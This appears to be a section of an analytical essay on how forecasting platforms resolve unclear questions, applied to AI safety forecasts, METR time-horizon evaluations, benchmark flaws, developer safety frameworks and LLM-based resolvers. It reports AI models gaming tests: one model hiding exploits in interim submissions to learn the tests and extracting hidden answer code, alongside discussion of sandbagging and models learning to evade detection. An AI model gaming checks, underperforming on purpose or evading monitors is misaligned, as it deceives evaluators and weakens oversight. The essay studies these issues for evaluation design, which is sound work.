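The last term is the penalty for reporting anything other than p. Under default No it is (0.30 − 0.194)², or about 0.011 per question, which is not much less than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 over 1,499 questions. It doesn't shrink as the questions accumulate, because it always counts against the forecaster who reports her belief about the event. Under annulment, the penalty for reporting that belief is about 0.002 on each question that gets a score. The Brier score is still proper in both cases, but it rewards her for reporting her belief about the resolution.

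The differences between the defaults depend on how likely the event is. With the same assumptions about evidence, the best forecasts are:

| Chance of the event | Default No | Annulment or last price | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 52.4% |

The even split comes closest to the truth at 30%, but only by luck. It pulls every forecast towards 50%, so it almost triples the forecast for a 5% event. This makes it a poor default for the many AI safety questions about unlikely disasters.

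For an event with a 5% chance of happening, default No produces Yes resolutions at close to the right rate, because false declarations replace nearly all the missed events. Below about 4.8%, it overstates the chance of the event. A 1% event would resolve Yes 2.6% of the time, and most of those resolutions would be wrong. Default No therefore makes forecasts too low for events that are reasonably likely and hard to prove, but not for all events.

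### What a reader can't see in 19.4%

The 19.4% is the chance that a model deceives someone and somebody proves it in time, plus a small chance of a false alarm. A policymaker who reads "19%" under a headline about deceptive models will probably take it as the chance that the deception happens at all, and so underestimate that chance by about a third.

She can't correct the figure without knowing how often such events come to light. If r is the forecast, d the chance that a real event is proved and e the chance of a false declaration, then

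P(event) = (r − e)/(d − e).

With d at 60% and e at 2%, a forecast of 19.4% implies a 30% chance of the event. The same forecast would imply a chance of about 20% if evidence emerged 90% of the time (d at 90%), and about 62% if it emerged only 30% of the time. Two readers who agree with the published forecast could therefore still disagree this much about how likely the event is.

For a hurricane or an election, d is close to one and the default hardly matters. The default matters most when the organisation that a Yes would embarrass also holds the evidence. For example, a developer can run the safety evaluation, own the test records and decide whether an outside auditor may see them. If the default is No, the developer can get that outcome without lying, by publishing nothing before the deadline.

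Suppose developers become more secretive, so that the public sees proof of a real event 20% of the time instead of 60%. The best forecast under default No falls from 19.4% to 7.4%, even though the models behave as before. Someone could conclude from this that safety research was working. If a new law then forced developers to publish, the forecast would rise, and the same person might think the models had become more dangerous.

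Annulment reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With proof at 20%, the best forecast among scored questions is 74/634, or about 12%, still far below 30%, because more of the real events have moved into the unclear column and annulment removes them from the count.

### Is No the right answer to silence?

The first argument for default No is that every question resolves on a known date, every forecast gets a score, and no dispute stays open for years. Platforms also cancel fewer questions. In the invented example, annulment would cancel 24.6% of questions, about three times the historical rate on Metaculus.

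There is also a reasonable argument that people who claim a model sabotaged its own test should have to prove it, because they are making a serious accusation against a company's product. Most sensational events that nobody has managed to document didn't happen, and a platform that left every unproved accusation open would have little left to score.

Another advantage of defaulting to No is that the resolver has less to decide. She only has to judge whether someone has shown that the answer is Yes. If unsettled questions are annulled instead, she also has to separate cases where the evidence rules out Yes from cases where it leaves the answer open, and forecasters whose scores depend on that distinction will argue about it.

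However, default No counts hidden events as absent. In the example, 120 of the 300 real events are recorded as not having happened. A forecaster who said 30% looks overconfident, because only 19% of her questions resolved Yes, and if she studies her record she will learn to say 19%. If a researcher later uses those resolutions to estimate how often such events occur, the error carries over into new forecasts that use the estimate.

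A default of No can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Presuming that an event didn't happen is sensible when outsiders would normally have noticed it, but much less so when only one company could have. Some developers' safety frameworks reverse the presumption, treating a dangerous capability as present until tests rule it out. With that default, the best forecast in the example would be 44%, which overstates the danger by more than a default of No understates it. Neither default suits someone who only wants the probability.

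### What annulment loses

Annulling the question is fairest to people who have already made forecasts. Nobody gets a bad score because the resolver picked the other reasonable reading or because a data source disappeared. On a platform where no money is at stake, little is lost except the forecasters' time.

The objection to annulling unclear questions is that they aren't a random sample. In the example, the event happened in 49% of the unclear cases but only 24% of the scored ones. A platform that annuls unclear cases bases its published track record on the questions that were easiest to settle, and readers may then trust its forecasts on the hard ones. If people with good judgement do especially well on unclear questions, the scores won't reflect that skill.

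*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an explainer about annulment on Manifold, adds two complaints. Annulment takes back the profits of traders who correctly predicted a price movement and had already cashed out, which surprises them. It also discourages people from working on a question if they think it may be cancelled. The explainer shows how a market's creator could cheat, using the example of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas. The creator bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, she wins, and if they don't, she raises concerns about fairness so that she can annul the market and recover her stake. An independent resolver prevents this version of the trick, but losing forecasters on any platform have the same reason to claim after the deadline that the question was ambiguous.

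A more basic problem arises when a question has no clear way to reach one of its outcomes. Metaculus accepts that some questions lean towards No because the burden of proof is high, as long as they have a clear way to resolve as either Yes or No. It warns against questions that have no clear mechanism for resolving No, and so can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. Such questions create bad incentives, because anyone who expects only the Yes cases to be scored should forecast close to 100%.

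The sandbagging question would become one of these if its writer removed the words "report that" and annulled unclear cases. Nobody could show that no frontier model had deliberately underperformed on any safety evaluation before 2028. In the table above, the 560 cases that the evidence ruled out would move to the unclear column, leaving 194 scored questions, all resolved Yes. A forecaster would then do best to answer 100%, even if they thought sandbagging almost impossible.

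A question about whether any model anywhere will do something needs a default of No, because nobody can check every model. Readers should treat the answer as a forecast of what people will report. Annulment suits a narrower question, such as whether a full audit of one named model will find that it sandbagged, because the auditors could clear the model and so provide evidence for resolving the question as No.

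### Can a better design recover the event?

One remedy is to ask a second question about disclosure. Metaculus can link two yes-or-no questions in a format called a conditional pair. Forecasters give the probability of the second if the first resolves Yes, and again if it resolves No. When the first question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition wasn't met. It scores the other when the second question resolves.

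The first question could be whether a law will require frontier developers to publish their full safety test records by a certain date, and the second whether anyone will report sandbagging. Suppose that real sandbagging is reported 90% of the time with such a law and 20% of the time without it, and that there is a 2% chance of a false report when no sandbagging has occurred. A forecaster who thinks sandbagging is 30% likely in both cases should put the chance of a report at 28.4% with the law and 7.4% without it. The first figure is close to the 30% the policymaker wanted to know, and the gap between the two gives her an idea of how much sandbagging would go unreported without the law.

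The gap is only a rough guide, because a disclosure law may change more than disclosure. Developers who know their records will become public may work harder to prevent sandbagging, or run fewer tests that could reveal it. Legislators may also pass the law because of a scandal, in which case the models were probably worse to begin with. If the law doesn't pass, nobody scores the more informative forecast. Still, with a pair of forecasts, forecasters have to state an assumption that a single number would hide.

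When evidence is slow to arrive, it helps to set one deadline for the event and a later one for the proof. If Polymarket had allowed even a day for confirmation, Strategy's filing would have settled the bitcoin market as Yes. Kalshi's rules let it postpone a contract's expiry when data arrives late, and the World Cup contract was to stay open if the match was postponed.

Suppose that, in the invented example, waiting two more years correctly settles half of the unclear cases. The best forecast then rises from 19.4% to 25.4% under default No, and from 25.7% to 29.0% under annulment. That is a large improvement for a one-line change to the criteria, but forecasters wait two years longer for their scores, and more members of a desk will have left by then. Waiting also doesn't help if the developer has deleted the records. The sandbagging question currently requires the report itself to appear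 before 2028, so giving the resolver a later date would change nothing. The writer would have to ask instead whether a model underperformed before 2028, as shown by a report published before 2030.

The easiest remedy is to publish how many resolutions were defaults. If the platform marked each No as either shown by evidence or assumed by default, readers would learn that 246 of the 806 Nos in the example, or 31%, were assumed. Researchers could also rescore the forecasts without those questions to see whether the ranking of forecasters depended on the default. But the share of defaults becomes known only after many similar questions have resolved, which is too late for someone who has to act on a forecast now. It also gives only a range for how often the event happened, which in the example is 19.4% to 44% of cases if all the clear resolutions were correct.

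It seems better to let people forecast the default outcome by offering three answers, "shown", "ruled out" and "unclear". A well-informed forecaster in the example would give them probabilities of 19.4%, 56% and 24.6%. The platform could score all three, and readers would see from the start that there was about a one in four chance that the evidence wouldn't settle the question. However, the resolver would have to decide what counts as ruled out, which isn't necessary when the default is "No", and "ruled out" would never be used for a question about every frontier model. All three answers are possible for an audit of one named model, and a developer that withheld its records would push the result towards "unclear" instead of "No".

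## How do safety evaluations settle results that a scoring script cannot?

To avoid a dispute, a question writer can tie a forecast to a test score that an evaluator will publish. But evaluators also get unclear results, and the default they choose for handling them helps determine how the forecast resolves. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, and the model cheated in some runs. Depending on how METR treated those runs, it could estimate that the model handled tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

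### One model, three scores

Each of these figures is a 50% time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an even chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

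P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is one half), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with an 11-hour horizon would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 100-hour tasks.

A script scores the runs, but it can't always distinguish a solution from a trick. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR finds such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then settle the scores, making the judgements the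 script leaves open, just as a desk does.

Their three options match the defaults for an unsettled forecasting question:

| Treatment of cheating | Matching default | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | No | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | Annulment | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Yes | more than 270 hours | – |

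The way an evaluator treats cheating can change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about 30 hours each. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Going by these tasks alone, its horizon is longer than 30 hours only if cheating counts as success.

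The real gap is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this suite because there is little data on where the curve crosses 50%.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its usual setup, so the result depended heavily on how well the reviewers spotted cheating and how they handled it. Discarding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

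METR's standard rule is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model achieved within the rules. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may well underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the cheating runs, like annulling unclear questions, leaves a sample that isn't random.

The standard rule also mixes ability with honesty, because two equally able models will get different horizons if one cheats more. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon if its instructions were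 worded differently.

In the end METR relied instead on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether METR would report a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June 2026. The answer is No under METR's standard rule and Yes under the other two treatments. A resolver could also annul the question because METR disowned all three figures. If the question had cited METR's regular tracker instead of the post, the resolver might have had no figure to use, since METR adds a model only when it has an estimate it is willing to endorse.

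A forecasting question that specifies METR's standard method can still resolve unexpectedly if METR changes its task suite. When METR did so in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A question on whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved No on the old suite and Yes on the new one, although the model hadn't changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

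Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that projects a steady doubling time depends partly on METR's choice of curve.

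### Who decides whether a test is fair?

Evaluators also have to decide which tasks to include. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks its fix with tests that the model can't see. Some of those tests reject correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to remove the bad tasks and, with the benchmark's creators, released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

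According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI dropped any task whose highest rating was 2 or more, so one developer could overrule the other two. The process removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI conceded that this was probably overzealous. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, dropping tasks on one objection would remove 27% of sound tasks, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

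Even this strict rule let many bad tasks through. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentioned that name.

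The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI had picked because a strong model struggled with them, and it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the others were all fair, a model that had not seen the answers in training could score at most 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. In that case, a question about whether any model would pass 90% would mostly have tested whether a model had seen the answers. OpenAI found signs that this had happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

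OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and escalated their disagreements. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Both counts could be too low, because neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

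OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

The two reviews named the same kinds of fault in 74% of cases. Figures like this are hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers would agree by chance, and this matters even more in safety benchmarks, where people label answers as harmful or harmless and most answers are harmless. Suppose two raters each call 10% of a model's answers harmful. If they chose at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

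κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 10% of answers harmful, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and when one rater calls an answer harmful, the other agrees only half the time. Under a tie rule that requires both raters to object, 5% of the model's answers count as harmful, but the figure rises to 15% if one objection is enough. A forecast about whether a model will stay below 10% could therefore resolve either way on the same labels, so the question should cite the tie rule along with the benchmark.

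Human judgement is also becoming a larger part of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, argue that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers judged none of the designs useful. No script could have established this, but anyone forecasting when a model will first succeed at the task is forecasting the opinion of METR's staff. This is intersubjective resolution by a small panel whose members all work for the same employer.

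### When doubt counts as danger

Developers use test results to decide how strictly to guard a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches its High or Critical threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework's second version, which METR used in its June post, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

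As a precaution, OpenAI will treat a model as High without proof that it has reached that threshold. It did this with ChatGPT agent for biological and chemical risks in July 2025, and with GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity in February 2026.

This makes sense because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile if

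pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

If L is nine times C, the developer should treat the model as dangerous once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. A forecast resolver has no such reason to lean towards Yes, because a wrong Yes and a wrong No damage the scores about equally. Many platforms also ask resolvers to answer No unless someone has proved that the event happened.

A "conservative" decision usually means No on a forecasting platform and Yes in a safety framework, because each group uses the word for avoiding the mistake it fears more. OpenAI has used it in opposite senses in its work on coding benchmarks. In 2024 it combined ratings "conservatively" by removing any task that at least one developer doubted. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it called the agents' labels conservative because they undercounted the broken tasks. Resolution criteria that call for "a conservative reading" should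 therefore specify which mistake the resolver must avoid.

METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, so a model gets no credit for abilities it hasn't properly shown. This is conservative for forecasting, but in a safety decision it may make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

Forecasters also shouldn't count precautionary classifications as confirmed cases. Suppose a developer has treated ten models as High, and each had, on average, a 40% chance of having the capability. A researcher who recorded ten crossings would overstate the expected number by six.

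### Was the threshold reached?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy plays a similar role to OpenAI's framework. Both companies judge their own models, though outsiders can review those judgements. In November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

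One dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the company didn't adequately support this conclusion. A hurried resolver could easily misread that as a finding that the risk was high.

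*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with passages from the private version that METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

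In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

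A question on whether the threshold "was reached" by August could resolve in several ways on this evidence. A resolver who relies on Anthropic's public statement should say No. One who requires an outside finding should probably also say No, since METR found only that a crossing was plausible. One who follows the precautionary rule should say Yes, because nobody had ruled out a crossing. A platform that annuls questions when the evidence conflicts could annul this one.

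These readings also lead to different forecasts, and a reader who sees only the words "was reached" can't tell which reading a forecaster means. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will have some dangerous capability by a certain date. She expects the developer to treat the model as having reached the threshold 90% of the time if it has the capability and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If precautionary treatment counts, she should forecast 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. If the developer must instead announce definitive evidence, which she expects in 40% of the cases where the model has the capability and in none of the others, she should forecast 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

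A more precise number in the criteria would help only to a limited extent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A question asking whether the rate had at least doubled would resolve Yes based on the newspaper's summary and No based on METR's central estimate. The interval can't settle the question, because 2 lies well inside it.

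The threshold can also change while a question is open. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August Anthropic had replaced some simple definitions with more detailed ones. A question should therefore cite a dated version of the framework, much as Parallel wanted writers to cite a numbered version of its dictionary.

### How much can an outside reviewer disclose?

A resolver who relies on an outside reviewer needs to know what the developer allowed that reviewer to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

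Anthropic had even broader rights over an October 2026 review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part of their text. It made no redactions, and they kept all of their conclusions. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they expected different terms in future.

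METR got much more access for the study of research speed but could publish much less of what it learned. It spent 11 weeks on the study, saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

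His reasons are plausible, but a forecasting desk can't properly hear an objection to METR's conclusion, because neither the desk nor the objector can see the evidence. The desk can still resolve a question about what METR concluded, so the criteria for such questions should treat the reviewer's published finding as the event being forecast.

In the sandbagging question, "conservative" means opposite things for the developer and the resolver. If a frontier model scores low on a test for dangerous abilities, and auditors find the result "consistent with" deliberate underperformance, the developer has good reason to disregard the score and treat the model as dangerous. The resolver can agree with that decision and still resolve the question as No, because a precaution isn't a report that the model sandbagged. The question writer should state this in the criteria, or forecasters will argue that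 the developer's safeguards prove the case for Yes.

Evaluators can reach firmer conclusions if they get enough access. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the result. But such a result is only as reliable as the evaluators' ability to detect underperformance. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

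## Can language models resolve the questions?

Human review is slow, and the people best qualified to judge a safety question have the least time to do it. Language models can read the criteria, search the web and return a verdict within minutes, so several groups have tested them as resolvers. The models do well when somebody has published the answer, but there is much less evidence that they can make residual judgements.

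### Four errors in a hundred

Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 questions about late 2025 with web-searching agents, which are language models that can run many searches before they answer. Three agents used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt from the other two. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents to interpret the criteria extremely literally, find the named source, and say where their own argument was most likely to be wrong, which would give anyone who wanted to object a starting point.

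The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of them outvoted the third, Opus sided with the majority 74% of the time. The system annulled only five questions, all on Opus's decision. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

The expert who resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand found four errors. One Yes should have been a No, one No should have been a Yes, and the system had failed to annul two questions. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at 4.9% because theirs is a Bayesian estimate. They began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the sample:

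(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

The 95% interval for the system's error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly one question in 60 to one in ten.

The missed annulments matter most for residual judgements. The system identified only one of the three questions that the expert annulled. At the expert's rate, it should have annulled about 45 of the 1,499 questions. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they are consistent with the researchers' observation that Gemini tended not to annul questions. The published prompt probably made this worse, because it called for a Yes or a No and included annulment only as a possible weakness in the answer.

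Agents also have trouble showing that something didn't happen. The Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because a lack of search results doesn't show that the list is unchanged. Someone has to check the database. Most agents the researchers had tried also struggled to use search forms and to extract figures from long PDFs, which is how AI developers publish much of their safety evidence.

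The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, one person would need about 325 hours to resolve the whole set, but only 28 hours to check the 131 questions on which the agents disagreed. Checking only those would be worthwhile if they contained most of the errors.

### Different models, shared mistakes

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, tested whether models from different developers would correct each other. It used 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three read the same packet of up to ten web sources, then answered Yes or No and stated their confidence.

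On their own, the models were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4%, which is only about 12 questions more than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of three models that were each right 82% of the time would have been right far more often:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no association and 1 means the models erred on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Extra votes add little when the voters, whether models or people, make the same mistakes.

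Some of this correlation comes from the design. Three models that read the same ten sources will all miss a fact that none of the sources contains. Separate searches might have made their errors less alike. But the models also misread good evidence in the same way. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion. The correct answer was Yes, but all three models answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

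Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider, and the final accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to persuasive but wrong arguments, but the thesis's own figures don't support that explanation. The models changed 88 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain why the group got about 80 more questions wrong than a simple majority vote. The models were already doing worse before the debate. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without a debate. A difference in the prompts may have caused this, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether debate itself does harm.

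### When should a person take over?

Kota proposes accepting the models' answer only if all three agree and their average confidence is above 0.91, the median in the study. Every other question goes to a person. The thesis gives the accuracy for each group, from which one can work out the number of errors:

| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
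| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

A platform that sent only the split votes to people would miss 114 of the 203 errors. Kota's stricter rule would miss only 12, but people would have to resolve 626 questions, more than half of the total. At 13 minutes each, that would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for all the questions. The rule might also do less well on new questions, because Kota chose and tested the confidence threshold on the same data.

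Accuracy also varied with the subject of the question. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 60% of the ten about science and technology. These samples are small, but questions about AI safety have more in common with the company and science questions than with the sports ones.

Forcing a Yes or No also hides when a model has too little evidence. Kota suggests letting the models abstain, so that a question with two abstentions and a Yes would go to a person. UMA has a bot that can already answer "Too Early", and it costs about half a cent per resolution. Kota gives the bot's overall accuracy as about 90% in one passage and about 78% in another.

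### What does it mean to match a disputed outcome?

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been resolved. They told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official outcome in 89.6% of markets, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4% and a search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%.

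They didn't run the same models on undisputed markets, so it is hard to say how much accuracy falls when people disagree. The closest comparison is a test by the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, which Kota describes. A resolver using GPT-4o matched the outcome in 89.3% of 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket markets, 11 points above GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed markets. The two tests used different search methods, so the gap is only weak evidence that disputed cases are harder.

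Many of the 259 disputed markets may also have been easy to resolve. Most first challenges on Polymarket end in a new proposal that nobody disputes, so the only problem may have been that the first proposal came too early. Getting those markets right doesn't show that a model can settle a contested question, such as what counts as a suit.

All these accuracy figures also depend on which answers the researchers treated as correct. Bosse and colleagues used one expert's careful work, Kota used Kalshi's decisions, and Wen and colleagues used UMA's outcomes, which voters with money at stake sometimes help to decide. Suppose UMA's outcomes are right 90% of the time. A model that matches 90% of them could then be right anywhere from 80% of the time, if it makes all of UMA's mistakes and some of its own, to 100%, if it disagrees with UMA only when UMA is wrong.

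In some disputes, no further fact would show who was right. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" peace deal, when the parties had reached an interim agreement that might not have qualified. Everyone could read the agreement, so the dispute was about what "permanent" meant. If a model gives the same answer as the voters in a case like this, it has matched their interpretation. That may be useful to a trader, but it doesn't show that the interpretation was a good one.

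A model with web access may also match the voters because it has found the market price, which often shows which side traders expect to win before the vote ends. UMA's bot deliberately compares its answers with live Polymarket prices. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes on ordinary questions, but in a dispute the price is partly a forecast of the ruling, so it isn't an independent check.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. A platform could use such predictions to decide which questions need a human judge. On an even mix of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that unclear wording isn't decisive and that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports. Another possible explanation is that the models missed ambiguities that traders noticed.

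### The case for a predictable judge

The best argument for a model resolver is that forecasters can know in advance how it will behave. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes this case in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A market's creator would commit to an exact model version and prompt before trading begins, so anyone who disliked them could stay away. The model would own no tokens, and nobody could bribe it. Hall argues that predictability matters more than perfection because traders could allow for the model's mistakes. The publisher, an investment firm, has an interest in the idea because it backs Gensyn, whose platform uses models to settle markets.

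Models may well apply long rules more consistently than voters, some of whom will skim the criteria or remember only the headline. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the disputed markets, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether token holders would vote the same way twice. Repeating one question also doesn't show whether a model will interpret a word like "deliberately" the same way in two different cases, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Answers also vary with the prompt. In tests by Bosse and colleagues, two agents with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent at least 100 times.

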